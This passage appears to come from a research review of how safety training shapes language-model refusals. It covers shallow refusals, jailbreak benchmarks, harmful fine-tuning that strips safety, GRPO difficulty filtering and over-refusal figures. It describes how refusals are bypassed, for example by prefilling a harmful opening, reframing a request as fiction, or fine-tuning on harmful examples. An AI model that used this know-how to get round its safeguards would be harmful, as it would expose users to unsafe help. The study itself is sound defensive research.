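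Post-training can also change more than style. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the hypothesis held for how models represent a text but not for how they use that representation to answer a question about it. The change involved early-layer weights and affected the quality of the models' judgements.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, treat safety as a separate case. They argue that a model that can fulfil a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse and give it a few standard refusals. To test this, they compared the hidden states for a harmful request alone with those for the same request followed by a refusal or by the start of a harmful answer. In models with safety training, the hidden states for the request alone were clearly closer to those for the request with a refusal. Models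 trained only to follow instructions showed no strong preference for refusal. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient. If they are right, safety training adds the decision to refuse, even if the words of the refusal come from pretraining.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model can learn that decision in a narrow way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the next-token predictions of a chat model and its pretrained version at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

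$$D_t = \sum_v A_t(v)\,\log\frac{A_t(v)}{B_t(v)}$$

where $A_t(v)$ and $B_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model give to token $v$ at position $t$. The divergence is zero if the two models make the same predictions. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives the first a probability of 0.95. If the pretrained model gives that token 0.30, the divergence is about 0.96. If it gives it 0.90, the divergence is only about 0.02.

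For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the chat model's predictions diverged from the pretrained model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the two were close. The chat model's safety therefore depended heavily on how the answer began.

The opening has a similar effect on pretrained models. The pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, 16.4% when the researchers started its answer with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, a refusal is usually followed by more refusal, so safety training can achieve a low attack success rate just by making such openings more likely.

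Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute this shortcut to the training data and the reward. People who write reference responses rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so there is nothing later in the answer to penalise. When the researchers added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, the difference from the pretrained model extended further into the answer, and the model resisted several kinds of attack better.

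This limits what repeated sampling can show. In their tests, Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Sixty-four such answers to the parcel prompt are good evidence that the model usually opens with a refusal, but little evidence of what it would do after a different opening, because almost no answers in the sample have one. But both chat models are fairly old, and the depth of safety training may differ in newer ones.

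### Tokens the pretrained model still favours

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues counted base-favoured tokens at early and later positions in the answer. A token is base-favoured if the pretrained model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 such tokens at the earliest positions and 35 from about the fifteenth token onwards. In harmless contexts the counts were 30 and 25.

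The proposed explanation is that training gives a stronger signal at the start of an answer than in the rest, so safety training only partly changes later predictions. The counts alone don't establish this. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so unless the two models agree completely, the pretrained model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. The most frequent of these tokens were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, with few words connected to harm. The comparison also used a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may have come from the change of version or from ordinary instruction training.

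A separate experiment gives better evidence that these preferences matter. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing. The success rate of an attack that gets past the opening refusal fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than two points. Some difference between the pretrained and chat models therefore affects safety later in an answer. However, the intervention also raised the divergence between the two models from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of an answer and from about 0.5 to 6 later on. It may have worked by pushing the model far from its pretrained version in every respect, in which case the result would not show which of the remaining preferences are unsafe.

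### Unsafe answers that survive safety reasoning

One response to shallow refusals is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies how much unsafe behaviour remains after this training. Seven reasoning models, the teachers, read the relevant safety rules and wrote out their reasoning and a final answer to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 filtered the results. Six smaller student models then trained on the reasoning and answers without seeing the rules, giving 42 teacher-student pairs.

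The students were often inconsistent. When they answered each harmful test prompt eight times, they gave safe answers more than half of the time to many of the prompts they had answered unsafely on a single attempt.

The trained student's predictions were also closer to those of its starting model on unsafe answers than on safe ones, and so were its hidden states at the end of the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose whichever of the eight answers had the hidden state least like the starting model's. Averaged over the combinations, this reduced the attack success rate by a relative 28.2% on DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. Choosing at random made almost no difference. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Choosing by hidden state also lowered scores on school mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge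 by 11.4%, more than the "minimal loss" the paper claims.

The paper concludes that students retain unsafe behaviour from the "base model", but all six starting models were already instruction-tuned chat models, so the study cannot show that the behaviour came from pretraining. Similarity to the starting model is also only indirect evidence of where an answer came from. If a student made less use of its new reasoning in an answer, that answer would resemble the starting model's answers more and might also be less safe, even if the student had not retained that particular unsafe answer.

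The effect may be specific to reasoning training. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied the same selection rule to ordinary instruction tuning, the attack success rate changed by between −0.5% and 2.3%. They suggest that teaching a model to reason may produce the inconsistency. Deliberative alignment still made the models safer overall. The share of requests on which an adaptive attack succeeded fell from 88% to 68% for one student model and from 68% to 18% for another. So a model can learn a safer way of answering and still give some of its old unsafe answers to the same prompts.

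### New settings and further training

Safety training often carries over poorly to new kinds of prompt. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly halved the Llama model's rate of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT, but lowered it only from 55.5% to 47.8% on WildJailbreak. Preference training did better, but 21.8% of answers were still unsafe on WildJailbreak, compared with 1.2% on StrongREJECT.

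An "easy" label for a pretrained model may depend on how the tester laid out the prompt. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the pretrained Olmo-3-7B answered a harmless question about ending a Python process in all eight samples, but a short cue in the text could make it refuse. Other cues could suppress its refusal of a harmful request.

A new setting can also change what the model has to do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models that can call tools and found that refusals in text chat often didn't carry over to the same models' actions. A weaker refusal signal in the hidden states predicted an unsafe action in every model, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. But removing the refusal direction lowered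 text refusals in Command-R and raised them in the Qwen and Gemma models. A strong refusal signal is therefore useful evidence, but it can't replace a test of the model in its new setting.

Refusals fail the further fine-tuning check more clearly than any other. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that five models would open an answer with a refusal. After training on harmful examples, that probability fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. With the paper's own defence, it stayed between 0.34 and 0.77. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a few updates on harmful examples undid most of a chat model's safety and changed its predictions for the first few tokens most.

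Those are severe tests, and probably no learned behaviour would survive unlimited training against it. Ordinary task training is a fairer test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Mistral lost much of its safety even at the lower learning rate. A claim that a behaviour survives further training therefore has to specify the data, learning rate and number of updates.

### What an "easy" label licenses

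If a model refuses the parcel prompt once, the developer knows only that this model gave one answer that this judge called safe, with this wording and these sampling settings. A harmful rate from many samples measures how often the judge calls the model's answers harmful under the same conditions. Neither result shows that the model has internalised a rule against helping people deceive their neighbours.

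How many of the other checks a developer needs depends on how they will use the label. A developer who wants to leave an example out of a fine-tuning run mainly needs to know whether the model would still refuse after training without it, and a short trial run on similar data would test this. A developer who wants to rely on the refusal in a product that can take actions has to test requests for those actions. Hidden states can suggest which refusals are fragile, but so far they only partly predict behaviour.

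A "hard" label also doesn't show how widely a model has learned the behaviour. A model that fails on one wording of the parcel prompt may refuse nearly every other version, so it has mostly learned the behaviour. Another may fail on every version because it hasn't learned the behaviour at all. Classifying by a single native response would label the prompt "hard" for both models, although the first may need training on only a few unusual wordings and the second may need a broad set of examples.

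## Whether selection strengthens what the model already does

When developers choose examples by testing the model, its present behaviour influences what it learns next. If the model refuses the parcel prompt, that refusal may determine whether the prompt stays in the training set, and may then become the reference response. Training could therefore strengthen habits the model already has, including bad or irrelevant ones, and leave out the prompts on which it does worst.

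A filter that keeps only easy examples drops the cases where the model's behaviour differs from what the developer wants. It may also strengthen incidental features of the examples it keeps, as with Selective DPO's drift towards longer answers.

### Dropping failures or correcting them

*GR-SAP*, which mixes a model's own safety examples into its task data, directly compares dropping difficult prompts with keeping them and revising their answers to be safe. The model writes safety-related prompts and answers them, and a prompt counts as difficult if a classifier flags its answer as unsafe. Safety examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data in both cases. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on four sets of safety prompts, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks.

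| Safety data | Llama3 | OLMo2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| All of the model's own examples | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| The same, after filtering the prompts for quality and relevance | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| Filtered prompts, unsafe answers dropped | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Filtered prompts, unsafe answers revised | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Training Llama3 on easy examples alone removed about a fifth of its unsafe answers, while training it on a set that included corrected failures removed about nine tenths. For OLMo2, which was already much safer, dropping the failures worked almost as well as correcting them. Easy examples may therefore be enough to preserve good behaviour, but they did little to reduce Llama3's unsafe answers.

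The Llama3 result probably overstates the value of difficulty. Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, but the method draws equal numbers of easy and difficult examples when it has enough of both. Revision therefore also added many refusals, the type of example that Pham and colleagues found most useful. Some of the easy examples may be ordinary answers to sensitive questions, so a fairer comparison would use the same number of refusals on easy prompts. The study measured task accuracy and unsafe answers but not over-refusal.

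Adding more of this data did not help. As the share of safety examples increased from 10% towards 30%, Llama3's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak after training on GSM8K rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. The researchers attribute this to noise and a shift in the training data. The corrected failures may also have run out, so that easy examples made up a growing share.

### Training on the model's own answers

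It might seem that training a model on its own answers must strengthen its habits. But if the developer samples the answers at random and keeps all of them, the first update is zero on average. With $p(y)$ as the model's probability for answer $y$, the average gradient is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. If the developer keeps only the safe answers, and $P$ is the total probability of a safe answer, the average becomes

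$$\sum_{y\ \text{safe}} \frac{p(y)}{P}\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \log P$$

This update makes safe answers more likely as a group, so the filter determines the direction of training. A prompt that the model always answers safely has $P = 1$ and produces no update on average. These results hold only for the first update. If training repeats one sampled answer over several passes, it also favours that answer's wording. If the developer always uses the model's most probable answer, training favours the model's most common wording from the start.

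A prompt that the model always fails has no safe answer to keep, so it is excluded. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, this removed only 5 of the 5,000 prompts for the 8B model and 8 for the 3B model. But both models had already had safety training, and each had 64 attempts at every prompt. If a model answers a prompt safely 10% of the time, the chance of getting no safe answer is 90% with one attempt, 43% with eight and about 0.1% with 64. The single-attempt procedure that López-Ávila and colleagues examined discarded nearly a fifth of its prompts.

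Consistency training avoids part of this problem by taking the safe answer from an easier version of the prompt. Suppose a model refuses the plain parcel request but explains the hairdryer method when the user presents the request as a scene in a detective novel. The developer pairs the detective version with the refusal the model gave to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) kept only the harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered when they were disguised. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model, and each one corrected a current failure with the model's own answer.

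The method lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. The trained model's attack success rate averaged 5.7% over two safety tests, but it answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. A variant that trains the hidden states to match, instead of the words, answered 88.3% of these prompts but had an attack success rate of 38.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts that look harmful to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they did not add any.

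The paper acknowledges that consistency training teaches no new good behaviours. The training extends a model's existing refusals to new wordings, and it leaves out any harmful request that the model already answers when asked plainly. Including those requests could teach the model to be consistently unsafe.

### Remembering earlier training

Training on a model's own answers has a different effect when other training is changing the model at the same time. Let $p_0$ be the starting model, which wrote the answers, and $p$ the model in training. The average loss on those answers is

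$$-\sum_y p_0(y)\log p(y) = H(p_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p)$$

where $H(p_0)$ is a constant and the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero at the start. Once task training has shifted the model, these examples pull it back towards its earlier answers. This is the best case for easy examples, since they work as rehearsal even if they teach nothing new. But the pull does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so unfiltered answers also preserve the model's failures.

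Training a model on its own answers can reduce forgetting even when the answers have nothing to do with safety. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite each reference response in a task dataset and then trained it on the rewritten versions. In mathematics, they kept a rewritten response only if its final answer matched the original and otherwise used the original response, so problems the model could not solve stayed in the training set.

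Yang and colleagues tested whether a model stays safer when it is fine-tuned on answers it has rewritten in its own words. They gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B harmful requests followed by text designed to break through refusals. The model responded safely to 88.85% of them before fine-tuning, 26.54% after ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and 72.69% after fine-tuning on its rewritten Dolly answers. The difference was smaller for GSM8K, with 54.81% safe responses after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.58% with rewritten answers. Rewriting also slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K, from 31.9% to 34.4%. The safety figures are rough because safe responses were identified by keywords. They show that staying close to the model's own way of writing can protect its earlier training, but not that it can make an unsafe model safe.

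Training a model on its own answers doesn't always work better than training it on another model's. Irpan and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and found that models generally did worse after training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo than after training on their own. But Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training on refusals from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, than after training on its own. Another model's answers may do more harm when that model is much weaker than the one being trained.

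An informal forum report describes a more worrying effect of outside data, although it covers only one author's work with one model. The author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 supposedly benign conversations in which GPT-4.1 wrote the final answers. An AI judge then rated 4.99% of the fine-tuned model's coherent answers as misaligned when the system prompt included the model's default statement of identity, and 2.08% when it did not. The starting model gave no misaligned answers in either case. Two more training runs produced similar gaps.

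The default identity line had accidentally appeared in every training example, so the model may have tied what it learned to that line. The report does not show that the problem arose because the answers came from outside Qwen. Some earlier turns in the conversations may have been mildly harmful, and the author did not train a comparison model on Qwen's own answers. Nearly all of the difference between the two system prompts came from 18 test questions the author wrote.

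### Prompts that give no gradient

A prompt can also stay in the training set and still teach nothing, since GRPO, as explained earlier, learns only from groups whose answers earn different rewards. If answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers earns a reward $R_i$, its group-relative advantage, in the form given by *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

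Here $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ignoring GRPO's limits on large steps, the update follows the average of $A_i \nabla \log p(y_i)$ over the group, so a positive advantage makes an answer more probable.

Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe answer 0. Then $\bar R$ is the share of safe answers and $s = \sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$. Each safe answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\bar R)/\bar R}$ and each unsafe one $-\sqrt{\bar R/(1-\bar R)}$. Putting these into the average gives

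$$s\,\Big[\,\text{mean of } \nabla\log p \text{ over safe answers} \;-\; \text{mean of } \nabla\log p \text{ over unsafe answers}\,\Big]$$

The factor $s$ is 0.5 when half the answers are safe and 0.33 when one in eight is unsafe. If all the answers earn the same reward, every difference $R_i - \bar R$ is zero and so is $s$. *DSPO* (2025) calls the resulting advantage "zero or undefined", and in practice the rewards contribute no gradient.

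In a mixed group, however, where seven answers explain how to reseal the parcel and one refuses, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the rare safe answer and discourages the model's usual behaviour. As long as an outside judge sets the rewards correctly, GRPO does not just strengthen whatever the model does most often.

Such groups are uncommon for prompts that the model rarely fails. With eight answers per group and a failure rate of 5%, all eight are safe in $0.95^8$, or 66%, of groups, so the model learns nothing from about two thirds of them. At a failure rate of 50%, that share is less than 1%. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, even a prompt that barely makes the hardest half, with a harmful rate of about 9.4%, would produce eight safe answers 45% of the time.

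### Filters for mixed results

Researchers have built filters based on this property, mainly for mathematics. *DAPO* (2025) describes one that discards every prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. As training proceeds, more prompts get only right answers, so without the filter fewer prompts contribute to each update. The filter let the model reach the same performance faster.

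*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter filter that keeps prompts of medium difficulty, such as those the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. Training with this filter outperformed plain GRPO with fewer than half as many updates. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps harder prompts, those for which at least half of the answers, but not all, are wrong. It also permanently removes any prompt on which more than 80% of the answers are right.

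Filtering does not always help. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average score of 70.6 with a filter like DAPO's and 71.2 without it, although a difference this small may be due to chance.

The table lists the percentage of groups that would pass each rule, where a group is eight answers from the model to one safety prompt.

| How often the model answers unsafely | Any mixed result | 2 to 6 safe answers | 1 to 4 safe answers |
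|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 34 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 20% | 83 | 50 | 6 |
| 50% | 99 | 93 | 63 |
| 95% | 34 | 6 | 34 |

The first rule loses no information because the groups it discards have no gradient. The other two also discard groups the model could have learned from. This may be reasonable in mathematics, where a model that solves a problem 95% of the time needs little more practice on it. But a 5% failure rate on a dangerous request is much more serious if thousands of people send that request.

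Permanently removing prompts is riskier still. If the model answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least seven of eight answers will be safe, in which case *ReNCE*'s 80% rule would remove the prompt the first time the model tried it. If later training weakened the refusal, the prompt would no longer be there to restore it. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such filters, notes that difficulty estimates go out of date as the model changes.

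A group of sampled answers with no successes is also weak evidence that a prompt is beyond the model. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,023 mathematics problems, in five separate runs with eight answers per problem. An earlier study's rule for "unlearnable" problems excludes any problem that earned no reward in at least one of the five runs. The rule removed 218 problems, but sampling 128 answers to each later produced at least one correct answer for 116 of them.

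The method of combining the five runs also affected how many problems counted as "unlearnable". Excluding a problem only if it earned no reward in all five runs left 228 "unlearnable" problems instead of 74. The model still improved on these problems during training, at roughly a third of the rate for the "learnable" ones. The study covers one small model and one subject, but a safety filter that relied on eight answers would face the same sampling problem.

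### What laboratories do with safety prompts

It is unclear whether laboratories apply difficulty filters of this kind to safety prompts. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety training for Qwen3-4B with GSPO, another method that compares answers within a group. Under GSPO too, a safety prompt would give no gradient if all its answers earned the same reward. The report measures both safety and refusals on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, so its test can detect a model that improves only by refusing more.

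*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a way to build safety preference pairs that also works for easy prompts. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response is safe, and the rejected response is an unsafe answer that the developers get either by asking the model directly or by using a jailbreak template. A prompt that the model normally refuses can therefore still yield a pair with a clear contrast. For harmless prompts, the developers instruct the model to refuse and use the resulting over-refusals as the rejected responses.

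Graded rewards also let a model learn from prompts whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and uses a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless and ambiguous prompts. Eight unsafe answers to the same prompt can then earn different rewards, so the model can learn to prefer the least harmful one.

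However, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If seven refusals score 0.99 and one scores 0.98, the lowest-scoring refusal has an advantage of −2.65, the same as one unsafe answer among seven safe ones under yes-or-no rewards. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* requires a minimum variance before it uses a group, which would exclude such cases.

### Whether answers become narrower

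Self-reinforcement is strongest when the model's own answers determine the reward. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method that samples 64 answers to each prompt and rewards those that match the most common one, with no outside judge of whether that answer is right or safe. They trained five chat models on competition mathematics mixed with harmful prompts from one of three sets, and tested each on unseen prompts from the same set.

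They conclude that this training amplifies whichever behaviour is dominant, but their figures support that only in part. The attack success rate fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set, stayed the same in one and rose in one. If the conclusion were right, the rate should have risen in the three combinations where the model answered most of the harmful prompts unsafely before training. It rose in one of them, from 82% to 94%, but fell in the other two, from 90% to 88% and from 74% to 0%.

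Khattar and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The method compares only the end of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while the endings of harmful answers vary, so refusals can win the vote even when they are a minority of the answers. On this account, the training strengthens the most repeated ending, which may not come from the most common behaviour.

The models also began to use stock phrases when answering mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-1B often called a problem "classic" and answered 0, even when that was wrong. Llama-3-8B solved 14.0% of the problems after training on mathematics alone, but none after training that also included the set of harmful prompts it was most vulnerable to. This is evidence that rewarding agreement can narrow a model's answers, at least when the training data mixes two very different tasks.

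Safety training shows weaker signs of narrowing. Irpan and colleagues remark that consistency training on exact words seems to make a model's replies less varied, but they did not measure this. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* applies jailbreaks to prompts before the model writes its reference responses, and far fewer of those responses open with a conventional refusal than without this step. The way a developer collects a model's own answers can therefore affect how formulaic they are.

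None of these experiments selected data over several rounds and measured the range of answers or expressed values after each round, so they don't show whether repeated selection would make a model's views more uniform on questions where people reasonably disagree. That could happen without changing the attack success rate, because the minority answers that disappeared might all have been safe.

### Reaching the prompts a model always fails

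When every sampled answer to a prompt fails, the simplest remedy is to sample more. If a model responds safely 2% of the time, eight attempts have a 15% chance of including a safe answer, while 64 have a 73% chance. *EFRame* (2025) does this for difficult reasoning prompts and keeps only the correct answers from the extra round. It discards more than 95% of that round's answers, and it can't help if the model never succeeds.

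A hint can make the model more likely to succeed. Chakma and colleagues mention methods that give the model extra information or the beginning of a correct solution. In safety training, the hint would be a stronger instruction to refuse, which worked for López-Ávila and colleagues, or the first words of a refusal. The developer can then remove the hint and train the model to give the same answer to the original prompt.

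A stronger model can supply the rest. Plain refusals do not require one, because a developer can attach a fixed sentence to any harmful prompt, although fixed and borrowed refusals may increase over-refusal. A stronger model is more useful when a good answer must separate the harmful and harmless parts of a request. Its answers will probably be further from the style of the model being trained, so a developer may need to mix in some of that model's own good answers to limit forgetting.

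Quotas can limit how much of the training set is selected by difficulty score. *MMR1* (2025) fills part of each batch with prompts chosen for their expected variation in reward, updating the scores during training, and draws the rest uniformly at random. In safety training, the random part would keep some easy prompts as rehearsal and give the model more chances at prompts it had failed. But it would rarely include uncommon kinds of harm. A quota for each category could guarantee their inclusion, though only for categories that a developer has thought to list.
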